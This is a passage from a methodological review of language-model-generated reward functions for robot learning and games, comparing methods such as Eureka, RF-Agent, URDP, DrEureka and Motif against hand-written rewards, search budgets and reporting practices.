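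$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Equal ratings give each method a 50% chance, and a lead of 100 points gives the stronger one 64%.

ERA-S came first overall and ERA-U second. The 95% intervals separated ERA-S from REvolve and ERA-U from RDA, but ERA-U's lead over REvolve was apparently too small to be clear. Every method reached the maximum score on InvertedPendulum, the balancing task. Of the other 20 tasks, ERA-S had the highest average on nine and ERA-U on three, the two tied on one, and a published method won the remaining seven.

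If every comparison counts equally, the ranking depends mostly on the simpler suites. Meta-World and Gym MuJoCo supply 1,500 of the 1,650 comparisons between any two methods that ran on all four suites. The intervals cover only variation between searches on these 21 tasks, so the methods might rank differently on other tasks.

ERA-S and ERA-U still ranked first and second when the researchers left out the seven tasks they had used during development, including the four on which they had tuned ERA-U. The check is imperfect because it kept four tasks from the experiment with 30 choices, and both ERA methods use the checkpoint rule that helped most clearly in that experiment. The researchers didn't use Assistax or HumanoidBench for the tuning or that experiment.

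The ERA methods still had an advantage, because the researchers tuned only them for this program, model and budget. Like RDA, both also carry policies over between rounds. Carrying policies over probably explains little of their lead, since it wasn't one of the four choices that clearly helped, and Lee and colleagues found that it raised Eureka's success rate by only five points.

It is also hard to tell which of the five additions produced ERA-U's lead over RDA. The version just before ERA-U scored only 0.01 above RDA, but its searches used about a third as many simulator steps. ERA-U both added the checkpoint rule and returned to the full budget, and the lead rose to 0.21. The researchers present both ERA methods as evidence that a small search over simple choices can beat more elaborate designs, not as finished products they recommend.

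### What BIRD leaves out

BIRD compares eight ways of searching for a reward, but the comparison includes no policy trained on the reference reward. Outside Meta-World, most of the supervised methods used the reference reward to score and rank candidates, and the language model received those scores as feedback. BIRD states in its introduction that model-designed rewards "typically far surpass human-written ones", but this claim rests on earlier work, mainly Eureka and Text2Reward. Adding a reference-reward baseline would have required little extra training. One training run on the reference reward for each search by a single method would have added 180 runs to the more than 50,000 used by the searches.

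The study also used only one model to write rewards, covered only robotic control, and did not look for ways to make the searches more efficient. None of its tasks involved the pairs of dexterous hands on which Ma et al. and Gao et al. tested their methods.

### One draft against one hand-written reward

Wang and colleagues compared hand-written rewards with rewards written by a language model in 13 environments, nine grid worlds and four simulated robots. The five conditions were no added reward, a reward the model drafted once, a reward the model drafted and then revised up to three times, a hand-written reward, and a curiosity bonus that rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, wrote the drafts, and the same learning algorithm trained every policy.

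The table gives average results on the robot tasks. In Reacher and FetchReach, an arm moves to a target, and the score is the success rate. In HalfCheetah and Hopper, the robot runs or hops, and the score is the total reward per episode.

| Task | No added reward | Hand-written | One draft | Revised draft | Curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 65.0% | 75.4% | 77.0% | 73.7% | 67.5% |
| FetchReach | 6.5% | 8.0% | 7.5% | 12.8% | 6.5% |
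| HalfCheetah | 1,864 | 2,287 | 2,190 | 2,215 | 1,580 |
| Hopper | 453 | 462 | 485 | 472 | 549 |

On all four tasks, the gap between the single draft and the hand-written reward is smaller than one standard error, so these results show no difference between them. The comparison is unusually fair to the expert because each of the ten runs used a new draft, so the averages describe a typical draft instead of the best of many. If anything, the expert had the advantage, since the hand-written rewards had tuned bonuses and the model had only one try. The tie on FetchReach means little, however, because none of the methods came close to solving it.

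Hopper also shows why a comparison should count the training used to search for a reward. Revising a reward took up to 600 extra episodes of training in short test runs. When Wang and colleagues instead used those 600 episodes to train longer with the task's default reward, the score rose from 453 to 882. The original version of their revision method reached only 525 with the same total number of episodes.

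That original version warned the model about reward hacking whenever the reward was high and the success rate low. Hopper has no success flag, so the success rate was always zero and the warning appeared in every round, which led the model to remove useful terms. Wang and colleagues replaced this check with one based on whether the total reward is rising or falling. The false warnings stopped, but as the table shows, the revised drafts still did no better than single drafts on the two running and hopping tasks.

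### An average search against the best of ten

Cardenoso and Caarls compared LEARN-Opt and Eureka with the original rewards in Isaac Lab. Both methods used GPT-4.1 nano and five rounds of eight candidates, and each ran ten times per task. Every search trained policies on one fixed seed. Cardenoso and Caarls then retrained policies with each final reward on that seed and four new ones.

The results on the new seeds are below. Lower scores are better for Cartpole (error in the pole's angle) and Quadcopter (distance from the target). Higher scores are better for the others.

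| Task | Original reward | Eureka, average | Eureka, best of ten | LEARN-Opt, average | LEARN-Opt, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole (error × 1,000) | 4.80 | 5.02 | 4.52 | 5.59 | 3.40 |
| Quadcopter (distance) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Ant (speed) | 7.04 | 5.55 | 7.82 | 5.30 | 8.07 |
| Humanoid (speed) | 5.79 | 3.99 | 5.90 | 4.46 | 5.42 |
| Cabinet (share of steps with drawer open) | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

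For both methods, the average search did worse than the original reward on all five tasks, but the best of ten searches did better on four of them. Whether the model appears to beat the expert therefore depends on whether a paper reports the best search or the average.

Not all of these gaps are reliable. The average search clearly loses on Humanoid, by about four standard errors, but its loss on Cartpole is well within the noise. Cardenoso and Caarls also picked the best of ten searches using the same four-seed averages they report, so luck raises the best-of-ten scores. On the cabinet task, the standard deviation between seeds was about 0.35. With that much noise, the best four-seed average among ten equally good rewards would be about 0.27 too high, which is more than LEARN-Opt's lead of 0.16 over the original.

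The cabinet results also show why retraining on new seeds matters. LEARN-Opt averaged 0.36 on the seed used in the search but 0.15 on new seeds, where the original reward averaged 0.36.

GPT-4.1 nano is a weak model by current standards, so a stronger one might do better in an average search. Cardenoso and Caarls tried LEARN-Opt with five other models and a combination of two, all fairly cheap, but the average search still fell short of the original reward in nearly every case. Better feedback helped more on some tasks. When they gave LEARN-Opt the benchmark score, its average on Ant rose from 5.30 to 7.01, about the same as the original reward's, and its results varied much less from search to search.

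LEARN-Opt and Eureka had matching budgets but different prompts, so the comparison between them was not fully equal. Eureka's prompt contained source code, while LEARN-Opt's contained a written description that Cardenoso and Caarls had prepared. They attribute Eureka's poor results on the cabinet task to a gap between the objective and the information in that code. LEARN-Opt's lead on that task may therefore be due as much to a better prompt as to a better search method.

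### Equal numbers of candidates

Gao and colleagues gave Eureka, REvolve and RF-Agent the same language models and the same number of candidate rewards, 80 per task on Isaac Gym and 512 on Bi-DexHands. They also trained policies on the human rewards. The table shows on how many of the seven Isaac Gym tasks each method scored higher than the human reward.

| Method | With GPT-4o mini | With GPT-4o |
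|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 3 | 5 |
| REvolve | 3, and one tie | 5 |
| RF-Agent | 6 | 7 |

Some of these wins are tiny. RF-Agent scored 5.91 on Humanoid with GPT-4o mini, against 5.89 for the human reward. But RF-Agent had or shared the best score on every task with both models, so its lead over the other two searches doesn't depend on a single result. On Bi-DexHands, with GPT-4o mini, it matched or slightly beat the human rewards on the three tasks where Eureka reached less than half the human success rate.

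The human reward was again a single fixed function, so conditions were equal only among the three searches. The standard deviations come from repeated training on each final reward, so the results don't show how much RF-Agent's lead would vary across repeated searches.

Gao and colleagues added two new tasks, partly because the models might have seen common rewards in their training data. In one, the four-legged Ant robot had to lie on its back, and in the other it had to run to a checkpoint and return. With GPT-4o mini, RF-Agent scored 0.73 on the first task and 0.82 on the second, Eureka 0.64 and 0.52, and the sparse reward 0.12 and 0.05. These results are good evidence that models can write useful rewards for tasks without published solutions. An expert could surely have written a reward for a robot lying on its back, which would have been a valuable comparison, but Gao and colleagues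 consider a hand-written baseline infeasible for such new tasks.

These reruns weaken one of Eureka's original claims. Ma and colleagues reported that it matched or beat the human reward on all nine of their Isaac Gym tasks. Gao and colleagues found it behind the human reward on Ant and Humanoid with both models, though Chang and colleagues found it slightly ahead on Ant. Cardenoso and Caarls also found it behind on both tasks when they averaged ten searches. The best of their ten searches was ahead on both, so the original result may have depended on Ma and colleagues reporting the best of five.

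### Matching the prompt

Equal budgets don't isolate the effect of revising a reward if the revised version also had a better prompt. In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues described common faults in rewards in the prompt for revision but not in the prompt for a single draft. They therefore ran a second test in which the two conditions differed only in feedback and revisions. Both had the same full description of the environment, warnings about common faults, first draft and training seed.

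The test used three models and two grid-world tasks: DoorKey, in which the agent finds a key and unlocks a door, and the harder KeyCorridor. Each row of the table averages ten pairs of runs.

| Model | Task | One draft | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey | 79.2% | 94.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | DoorKey | 91.1% | 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% |
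| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% |

None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. With Haiku, the better prompt changed the apparent benefit of revision from 39 points to 15 on DoorKey, and from a gain of 56 points to a loss of 6 on KeyCorridor. Much of the original apparent gain from revision therefore came from the prompt.

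The lack of significance doesn't show that revision is useless. With Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, four of the ten pairs improved, six tied and none got worse. Four improvements and no losses would happen by chance one time in 16, or one in eight if four losses would also count. Correcting for six tests raises the *p*-value to 0.75. With so few pairs that could change, this test could not have found a significant effect, however large the four improvements were.

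Wang and colleagues also compared their diagnostic feedback with a simpler search. Both methods used Haiku and the same number of model calls and training episodes. The simpler search wrote two drafts, kept the better one, revised it twice using only its scores, and trained on the best result. It averaged 98.4% on DoorKey and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, compared with 94.6% and 46.5% for the diagnostic method. Neither difference was significant, but the results give no reason to prefer the more elaborate feedback.

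### Do published gains survive?

Only some reported advantages hold up under equal conditions. BIRD found that REvolve did better than both Eureka and RF-Agent, which confirms REvolve's advantage over Eureka. It found no clear difference between RF-Agent and Eureka, so RF-Agent's advantage did not hold up. The additions that R\* makes to Eureka brought no consistent benefit either.

BIRD gave several methods smaller search budgets than they were published with, which may have hidden some differences but can't explain the whole ranking. It halved the number of candidates for Eureka and R\*, and reduced RF-Agent from 11 rounds to five, which leaves a tree search little time to return to promising branches. The project page for *Automated Rewards via LLM-Generated Progress Functions*, a rival method, reports that Eureka needs 48 candidates on Bi-DexHands to find a reward as good as the human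 one, so a search that stops at 40 would fall short. But REvolve had the largest cut, from 112 candidates to 40, and still came first among the published methods. RDA had twice its published number of candidates and led on only one suite.

The change of model is probably a better explanation for RF-Agent's result. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, RF-Agent's average human-normalised score was 1.07 above Eureka's with GPT-4o mini and 0.68 above with GPT-4o. That average depends heavily on the cabinet task, but the count of wins over the human reward shows the same pattern. Features that organize past attempts or correct the model's mistakes help less when the model already writes good rewards, and BIRD's model was much stronger than GPT-4o mini or GPT-4o. RF-Agent may still be worth using with a cheap model.

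The choice of tasks also affects the comparison. Hazra and colleagues designed REvolve for problems such as driving, where good behaviour is hard to measure, and had people choose between videos of the trained policies. BIRD replaced those choices with an automatic score. It also reduced REvolve's islands from 13 to three, because eight candidates per round would have left most of the 13 with a single member. Lee and colleagues designed RDA to follow instructions about how to do a task, but most of BIRD's scores don't measure whether a policy follows such instructions. The published methods already solved six of the ten Meta-World tasks, so better search could add little there. RF-Agent's clearest gains came on hard two-handed tasks with a weak model and 512 candidates, so BIRD's results don't contradict them.

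## Which speedups in robotics are established?

Researchers also say that model-written rewards make robot learning faster, which can mean four different things:

- Training speed: a policy needs fewer simulator steps to learn from the finished reward.
- Total compute: the whole project takes fewer steps, including the search for the reward.
- Human time: people spend fewer hours on it.
- Physical performance: the policy does better on a real robot, for example by walking faster.

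A method can improve one of these and worsen another. For example, Eureka's rewards may train policies quickly, but finding one reward took up to 400 training runs. Training speed has the best support of the four, though the evidence is mostly charts without step counts. Savings in human time have the weakest support because these studies did not time anyone.

### Training speed

Ma and colleagues plotted the average success rate across the 20 Bi-DexHands tasks during training. On average, policies learned faster with Eureka's rewards than with the human ones, even though the learning algorithm's settings had been tuned to the human rewards.

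An average learning curve reflects both how quickly a policy learns and how well it performs in the end. A reward that ends at 60% success will usually pass 40% sooner than one that ends at 40%, even if both take equally long to level off. The number of steps needed to reach a fixed success rate on each task would be a cleaner measure of speed. Eureka also chose its rewards by their scores within a training run of fixed length, which favours rewards that work quickly.

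Text2Reward adds little to this evidence. It singles out two of its 17 tasks, opening a cabinet door and pressing a handle, where policies learned faster with GPT-4's reward. GPT-4 had made the cabinet task itself easier, so the handle task is the clearer example.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) made a third comparison in *DrEureka*, a follow-up to Eureka for physical robots. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to run at 2 metres per second, once with GPT-4's reward and once with a human-written one. The human reward came with a curriculum, a schedule that raises the target speed as the robot improves. Without the curriculum, the robot made little progress with the human reward, and it learned faster and reached a higher level with GPT-4's. With the curriculum, the human reward worked about as well as GPT-4's. GPT-4's reward therefore usefully removed the need for a curriculum, but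 the policy trained with the human reward also had a harder task, because it had to learn to run at many speeds.

### When does a search pay for itself?

Suppose a search trains *N* policies, and the new reward then cuts the cost of each later training by a share *s*. The search has paid for itself after

$$K = \frac{N}{s}$$

further trainings. If one search trains 80 policies and the new reward halves later training, that is 80/0.5, or 160 further trainings. If it took five restarts to find the reward, it is 800. With a saving of only 20%, the figures rise to 400 and 2,000.

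Few robotics projects train that many policies on one reward, though a laboratory that uses the task to compare learning algorithms might. For someone who already has a working reward and needs only one working policy, a reward search takes far more compute than a single training run.

The calculation changes if there is no working reward yet, because an expert would also have to experiment. Suppose the expert needs 20 trainings to find a reward that works, but each later training with it takes twice as much compute as with the search's reward. The search then uses 60 more trainings than the expert, and the break-even point falls from 160 later trainings to 120. If the expert needs 80, the search uses no extra trainings. But if later trainings take the same compute with either reward, the search never makes up for its extra trainings. Since nobody recorded how many trainings went into the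 reference rewards, we can't do this calculation for the published comparisons.

Eureka uses a moderate amount of compute in absolute terms. One search took Ma and colleagues less than a day on a machine with eight A100 GPUs, so five restarts took less than five days.

### Cheaper searches

One way to lower *N* is to use other software for the jobs it does better than the language model. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, URDP, in which a language model proposes the terms of a reward and Bayesian optimization, a method that uses past results to choose which values to try next, sets their weights. Before training, URDP also drops candidates whose terms duplicate another's.

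The table compares URDP with Eureka, both using DeepSeek-V3. The first two columns of figures give the average number of trainings each search needed to reach its best result. The other columns give scores from a separate test in which both methods had the same number of trainings.

| Suite | Eureka, trainings | URDP, trainings | Human score | Eureka score | URDP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
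| Isaac Gym, 9 tasks (human-normalised) | 68.7 | 39.5 | 1.00 | 1.61 | 3.42 |
| Bi-DexHands, 20 tasks (success rate) | 80.1 | 57.8 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| ManiSkill2, 6 tasks (success rate) | 98.7 | 32.3 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.79 |

Yang and colleagues report that URDP needs 52.4% as many trainings as Eureka. That figure weights the three suites equally, although Bi-DexHands has more tasks than the other two combined. If every task counts equally, URDP needs about 61% as many. If its reward halved later training, URDP would break even after about 116 further trainings on Bi-DexHands and 65 on ManiSkill2.

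The division of labour makes sense given how Eureka's searches went wrong. Yang and colleagues found that Eureka's revisions made performance worse in 23% of the Isaac Gym cases they counted, and in three quarters of those the model had changed only the weights. On one task, Eureka kept switching between the same few sets of numbers. However, Yang and colleagues compared URDP with human rewards whose weights they had not tuned in the same way. They also took the human scores for Isaac Gym and Bi-DexHands from the Eureka paper, so small differences from those scores mean little.

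A saving reported by a method's inventors may also shrink when other researchers test the method. Bird's-Eye compared Eureka with R\*, another method that adjusts a reward's numbers separately from its structure, and found no consistent benefit from R\* when both had the same budget.

Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Reward World Models*, tried to write rewards that need no revision. To build their system, CRWM, they used Eureka and URDP to collect reward terms for 14 of the Bi-DexHands tasks, trained policies with many different weightings of these terms, and built a graph of which terms affect success. A language model then uses this graph to write rewards for new tasks. On the six remaining tasks, CRWM's average success rate was 0.85, about as good as URDP's after one to four rounds of revision.

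Yang and colleagues describe this as zero search iterations, but it still takes 16 trainings per task, because the model writes 16 candidates and someone has to train a policy on each to find the best. Eureka needed 80 trainings per task, including four rounds of revision, so CRWM saves 64. Preparing CRWM also takes trainings. If collecting the terms took one full Eureka search for each of the 14 tasks, that would be 1,120 trainings, and CRWM would have to be used on 18 new tasks to save that many, even before counting the trainings with different weightings.

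A method that finishes sooner doesn't always use less compute. In DrEureka, GPT-4 also chose how much to vary the simulator's physics during training. This took three hours, compared with 10 and 20 hours for two conventional optimization methods. All three methods trained policies for 16 settings, but GPT-4 proposed all 16 at once, so the policies could train in parallel. The other methods needed results from earlier settings before choosing the next ones.

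### How often generated rewards fail

A search also wastes training runs on rewards that don't work. In the CRWM paper, Yang and colleagues counted two kinds of failure among rewards generated for the 20 Bi-DexHands tasks. In "optimization collapse", both the reward and the success rate stay near zero throughout training. In "specification gaming", the policy earns a high reward but fails the task.

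| Method | Optimization collapse | Specification gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 21.2% | 10.4% |
| URDP | 12.6% | 4.7% |

One model-written reward for lifting a pot included the pot's upward speed, a signal so noisy that the policy learned nothing. Another, for opening scissors, rewarded the policy for every step the scissors were open, so it held them slightly open without finishing the task.

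Together, the two kinds of failure affect 31.6% of Eureka's rewards, or about 25 of the 80 in a search. A supervised search can use the success rate to discard these rewards, so they waste compute but rarely become the final reward. They matter more to someone who asks a model for one draft and uses it, because nearly one draft in three might fail if first drafts fail as often as later ones.

The count doesn't include human drafts, so we can't tell from it whether models fail more often than people. Yang and colleagues also don't give corresponding percentages for CRWM, and say only that its rewards stayed in line with success.

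### Human time

Robot designers would probably value saved working hours more than saved simulator steps, but these papers count training runs, calls to the language model and hours of computer time. Since they don't measure people's working hours, the best available evidence is a list of the work that people still do.

Text2Reward needs an expert's outline of the simulator, a list of useful functions, a library of working rewards for its few-shot version, and sometimes a person's feedback on videos. Eureka needs none of these, but people still have to write the task description and the function that calculates the benchmark score.

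DrEureka's prompts show how much expertise a task description can contain. For the running robot, the prompt specifies a speed of exactly 2.0 metres per second, a torso height near 0.34 metres, an upright posture, smooth leg movements and joints that stay within their limits. GPT-4's final reward multiplies five terms, one for each of these requirements, so the people who wrote the prompt had already decided what to reward and supplied both target numbers. GPT-4 still saved them considerable work by turning the list into a formula and balancing its parts, since the human-written reward has 12 terms with hand-picked weights.

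When Ma and colleagues left out these instructions and kept only the speed target, the policy ran slightly faster in simulation (1.83 metres per second, against 1.70 with them), but it dragged three feet and a hip along the ground. With this policy, the real robot fell face-first at the starting line.

The other prompts contain similar knowledge. One for balancing on a ball includes a warning that the motor torques are large numbers and a suggestion to weight them by about 0.00001. One for turning a cube includes the real cube's mass, 46 grams. People also chose the success criterion for each task and the range of values to test for each physical property.

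DrEureka also adds some work. It produces 16 sets of simulator settings and cannot predict which will work best on the robot, so people have to test policies from all of them. These tests can be risky. In two experiments where GPT-4 had less guidance on the settings, 15 of the 16 policies moved dangerously, and many tripped the robot's motor protection.

### Physical robots

A policy trained in simulation may fail on a real robot because the simulator gets friction, weight or motor strength slightly wrong. Engineers often deal with this through domain randomization, which varies these properties during training so that the policy learns to cope with a range of values. DrEureka uses GPT-4 for both the reward and the randomization. It first finds a reward with Eureka's search, then tests how far each property can change before the resulting policy fails. Within those limits, GPT-4 chooses which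 properties to vary and by how much.

Ma and colleagues compared the results with an existing human-designed set-up for the Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot. The target speed was 2 metres per second on a 5-metre track.

| Reward | Randomization | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 1.32 ± 0.44 | 4.17 ± 1.57 |
| GPT-4 | None | 1.21 ± 0.39 | 4.17 ± 1.04 |
| GPT-4 | Human | 1.35 ± 0.16 | 4.83 ± 0.29 |
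| GPT-4, average of 16 settings | GPT-4 | 1.66 ± 0.25 | 4.64 ± 0.78 |
| GPT-4, best of 16 settings | GPT-4 | 1.83 ± 0.07 | 5.00 ± 0.00 |

The typical DrEureka policy was 26% faster than the human-designed one, and the best was 39% faster. Most of the gain appeared only when GPT-4 chose the randomization as well as the reward. With the human randomization, policies trained with GPT-4's reward reached 1.35 metres per second and those trained with the human reward reached 1.32, a difference far smaller than the variation between runs. Ma and colleagues don't report results for the human reward with GPT-4's randomization. If that combination also reached about 1.66 metres per second, the speed of the typical DrEureka policy, the randomization would explain the whole gain.

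The human-designed policy was also trained to follow commands for many speeds, while DrEureka's policies had to learn only one. The samples are small, with three seeds per setting, and Ma and colleagues don't say how many times each policy ran on the robot. The reported distance of 4.83 ± 0.29 metres matches three runs of 5, 5 and 4.5 metres, so some averages may come from only three runs. Ma and colleagues put little weight on which policies performed better. They aimed to show that the method produces useful policies for real robots, and the results support that.

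In the second test, the LEAP robot hand had 20 seconds to turn a cube as far as possible without seeing it. The human-designed policy turned it 3.24 radians on average, about half a turn. The best DrEureka policy managed 9.39, about one and a half turns. That is 2.9 times as far, or 190% more, though Ma and colleagues describe it in their introduction as nearly 300% more. The average DrEureka policy turned the cube 4.67 radians but held it for only 16.3 seconds, while the human-designed policy never dropped it.

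The two rewards had somewhat different goals. The human-designed reward does not increase for turning faster than 0.25 radians per second, or 5 radians in 20 seconds, whereas GPT-4's continues to increase above that speed. This can't be the whole explanation, because the human-designed policy did not reach even 5 radians. Still, the comparison measures total rotation, and only GPT-4's reward encouraged turning faster than that limit.

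A more recent test measured how well a robot moves rather than how fast. Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026), in *ROOT*, used a reward search in which a model watches videos of the trained policies and keeps a record of past attempts. They trained a trotting policy in simulation and ran it on a Unitree Go2, a newer four-legged robot. They compared it with the manufacturer's controller and a policy trained on a hand-engineered reward, with seven or eight trials each.

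ROOT's policy had the most regular stepping rhythm and the most consistent timing between diagonal legs. The manufacturer's controller came closer to moving the diagonal legs at the same moment, as an ideal trot requires. These measures probably favour ROOT, because Sadikoglu and colleagues asked their system specifically for a steady trot, while the hand-engineered reward was for locomotion in general. The test shows that a model-written reward can produce a good gait on a real robot, but not that it makes the robot faster or saves time.

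Other hardware results are demonstrations or indirect tests. Xie and colleagues ran policies from Text2Reward on a Franka Panda arm, which picked up a cube in one task and stacked one cube on another in the second. A camera system estimated where the cubes were, and the policies needed some calibration and added noise in training. The main results are videos and still images, with no success rates and no comparison to a policy trained on the expert's reward. They show that the policies can transfer to a real arm but don't measure how reliably they do so.

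In the CRWM study, Yang and colleagues had people steer a robot by remote control through 25 successful and 25 failed attempts at each of three tasks. CRWM's generated rewards rated the success higher in 96.5% of success-failure pairs, compared with 53.9% for rewards written without the graph. This is a useful check, but the study ran no trained policy on the robot, and a reward can rank finished attempts correctly and still be hard to learn from.

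### New skills without a human attempt

Two of the best-known demonstrations have no human baseline. In one, DrEureka trained the Go1 to balance and walk on a yoga ball. It stayed on for an average of 15.4 seconds in the laboratory, where a person held it on a horizontal leash to keep it within a safe area. Outdoors, with its speed limited, it kept going for more than four minutes, even when people kicked the ball or let some of the air out. This is impressive because the simulator could not model a soft, bouncy ball. But no expert tried to write a reward for the same task with the same simulator and randomization, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4 was faster or better than a person.

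The other is Eureka's pen-spinning hand, which exists only in simulation. Ma and colleagues list it among tasks that were "previously not feasible by manual reward engineering", but they compared the final policy only with versions of their own method. A policy trained only to turn the pen to random orientations could not complete one spin, and neither could one trained on the spinning sequence from scratch. The policy that succeeded was trained first on random orientations and then on the spinning sequence.

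Ma and colleagues could fairly easily have added a matched human baseline, because the cube-turning task they adapted already had a human-written reward. They could have put that reward through the same two stages of training. If the hand had then spun the pen, the success would be due to the training sequence rather than to Eureka's reward. If it had failed, the case for Eureka's reward would be much stronger.

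## What is established in games?

The pen-spinning hand had no human-written reward to compare with, and games usually don't either. A game comes with its own score or goal, so researchers can train an agent on that without writing a dense reward. They compare the model's reward with the game's own, or with a curiosity bonus for exploring. Beating either shows that the model's reward helps, but not that it is as good as an expert's.

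Games also change the problem of prior knowledge. Players have written guides and wikis about popular games for decades, so a model may have learned how to play one well even if its training data contained no reward code for it.

The table shows which comparisons the models' rewards have won.

| Game | Against the game's own reward | Against a curiosity bonus | Against a human-written dense reward |
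|---|---|---|---|
| NetHack | Won | Won on most tasks | Not tested |
| Minecraft | Won | Won against existing general-purpose methods | Not claimed |
| Gran Turismo 7 | Not the comparison made | Not the comparison made | Won in 3 of 10 searches |
| MiniGrid, 9 tasks | Clearly won on 4 | Won on the harder key-and-door task, even after tuning | Clearly won on 1 |

### NetHack: a model as judge

NetHack is a dungeon game from 1987 whose levels change with every game. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to judge events in the game instead of writing reward code. NetHack shows a short message on 10% to 20% of its screens, such as "The door opens." For each of 500,000 pairs of these messages, Llama 2, an open model, chose the one that suggested more progress, or neither. The researchers then trained a small network to give each message a score *r* that fits these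 choices.

If *r* is above a threshold, the agent receives

$$\frac{r}{N^3}$$

where *N* is the number of times the message has appeared in the current game. The second appearance therefore earns an eighth of the first and the third a twenty-seventh, so repeating one event soon stops paying.

Agents trained only on this reward achieved a higher game score than agents trained on the score itself, and agents trained on both did best. The score rewards reaching new dungeon levels, so agents trained on it alone descended before they were strong enough to survive. Motif's agents fought more monsters, gained experience and lived longer. As in the grid world of Singh and colleagues, the best training reward differed from the measure used to evaluate the agents. But NetHack's designers wrote the score to rate players, so outperforming it is different from outperforming a reward that an expert wrote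 for training.

The comparison with curiosity bonuses is fairly strong because Klissarov and colleagues tuned the bonuses, trying six strengths for the main one, Random Network Distillation (RND). None of the bonuses significantly improved the game score. On tasks that reward only reaching the third or fourth dungeon level, agents with RND never succeeded, while Motif's agents made substantial progress. RND outperformed Motif on the easiest task, reaching the second level. The researchers also tried rewarding every message equally, but this was not competitive with Motif either, so it mattered which messages were rewarded.

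Motif's most striking result, a success rate of about 30% on the oracle task, needs a correction. The task is to find a character who lives deep in the dungeon, but Motif's agents almost never left the first level. They killed a yellow mold, ate it and began to hallucinate, which makes monsters look like other characters. If a nearby monster looked like the oracle, the game counted the task as complete. When the researchers stopped counting success during hallucination, Motif still sometimes found the real oracle, but less often.

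### How much did the language model add?

Motif needs a collection of messages before it can start, and Klissarov and colleagues gathered theirs from agents trained on the game score. Motif therefore depended on the score even in tasks that were supposed to offer only a rare reward. Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024), in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, say this required an extra billion game steps. Klissarov and colleagues describe ten training runs of that length, which would bring the total for their dataset to ten billion steps.

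ONI, a system by Zheng and colleagues, removes this step. A newer and smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, labels messages as helpful or unhelpful while the agent plays, and a classifier extends the labels to messages the model hasn't labeled. With five runs per method, this version matched Motif on every task except the oracle.

Zheng and colleagues also tested a baseline that doesn't call a language model. It represents each word by a standard list of numbers, adds these up for each message, and rewards messages similar to a one-sentence description of the goal. It divides the reward by *N*³, as Motif does. This baseline closely tracked or matched both Motif and ONI on the main tasks.

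So the gains over the game score are real, but they are weak evidence that a language model's knowledge of NetHack produced them. People supplied much of the necessary knowledge in the goal sentence, which recommends killing monsters, collecting gold and going down stairs. Motif's and ONI's standard prompts contain the same advice, as does a prompt in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (2024). The repetition rule was also essential. Without it, the word-based method never succeeded on any of the three tasks tested this way, and Motif's agents got stuck in loops.

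The language model was more useful for unusual goals. Zheng and colleagues asked for one agent that collects gold without killing monsters and another that does the reverse. The word-based method produced two nearly identical agents, presumably because both descriptions mention gold and monsters. ONI's two agents behaved differently from each other. ONI had an advantage, since its prompt also contained example messages that the researchers had relabelled for each goal. But Motif had already followed similar instructions without labelled examples. Compared with a prompt that gave no goal, an instruction to prefer gold led to 106% more gold, and an instruction to prefer combat led to 150% more kills.

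A count of game steps leaves out the computation behind the model's judgements. In a 20-hour run of about two billion steps, ONI's model labelled roughly 810,000 messages on a separate machine with its own graphics chip. Most of those labels were probably unnecessary, because the classifier version did about as well when the researchers kept only one in a hundred.

### Minecraft: GPT-4 revises its own code

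Minecraft players explore a world made of blocks, where the rarest materials lie deep underground. In *Auto MC-Reward*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write reward code for finding diamonds, trees and animals. GPT-4 writes a reward and then, in a separate call, checks it for errors. After an agent has trained on the reward, GPT-4 reads records of failed attempts and suggests changes.

The researchers fixed the sizes of the rewards, so GPT-4 chose only their signs:

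$$R = \text{sgn}(\text{sparse}) + 0.1\,\text{sgn}(\text{dense})$$

The sparse part covers final success and serious failures such as death, and the dense part covers progress along the way. This keeps any single step's reward small, but doesn't prevent reward flooding. The search for diamonds can last 60,000 steps, and a bonus of 0.1 per step would add up to 6,000 (before discounting), compared with 1 for finding the diamond.

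GPT-4's first reward had a loophole of this kind. It rewarded movement, so the agent walked back and forth to collect reward. GPT-4 changed the code to reward unvisited places, then added a penalty for lava in view because agents kept dying in it. The agent avoided the penalty by staring up or down, where no lava was visible. After GPT-4 limited the viewing angle, the agent learned to turn away from lava and keep searching.

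Li and colleagues report significantly better results than with the sparse reward or existing dense-reward methods. They describe the dense-reward methods as general-purpose aids to exploration, such as curiosity bonuses, so the comparison doesn't show an improvement over a reward written by an expert who knows Minecraft and could have penalised lava from the start.

Li and colleagues' agents completed the full task of obtaining a diamond, including gathering materials and making tools, 36.5% of the time. GPT-4 was given information about the game, and the agents started with behaviour copied from recorded play. This rate therefore measures the whole system, and how much the reward code contributed is unknown.

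### Gran Turismo: a comparison with a real expert

The strongest human baseline in these games is the reward behind GT Sophy, an agent that outraced top human players in the driving game Gran Turismo. Reinforcement learning experts and game designers refined that reward over time. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, tested whether language models could match it. (Michel Ma led this work, and Jason Ma led Eureka.)

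The researchers asked for an agent that wins races while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. In each of four rounds, GPT-4o wrote ten rewards and the system trained policies on five. GPT-4.1 compared the policies in pairs, using video and driving data, and one researcher commented on the winner. The search had no access to a benchmark score.

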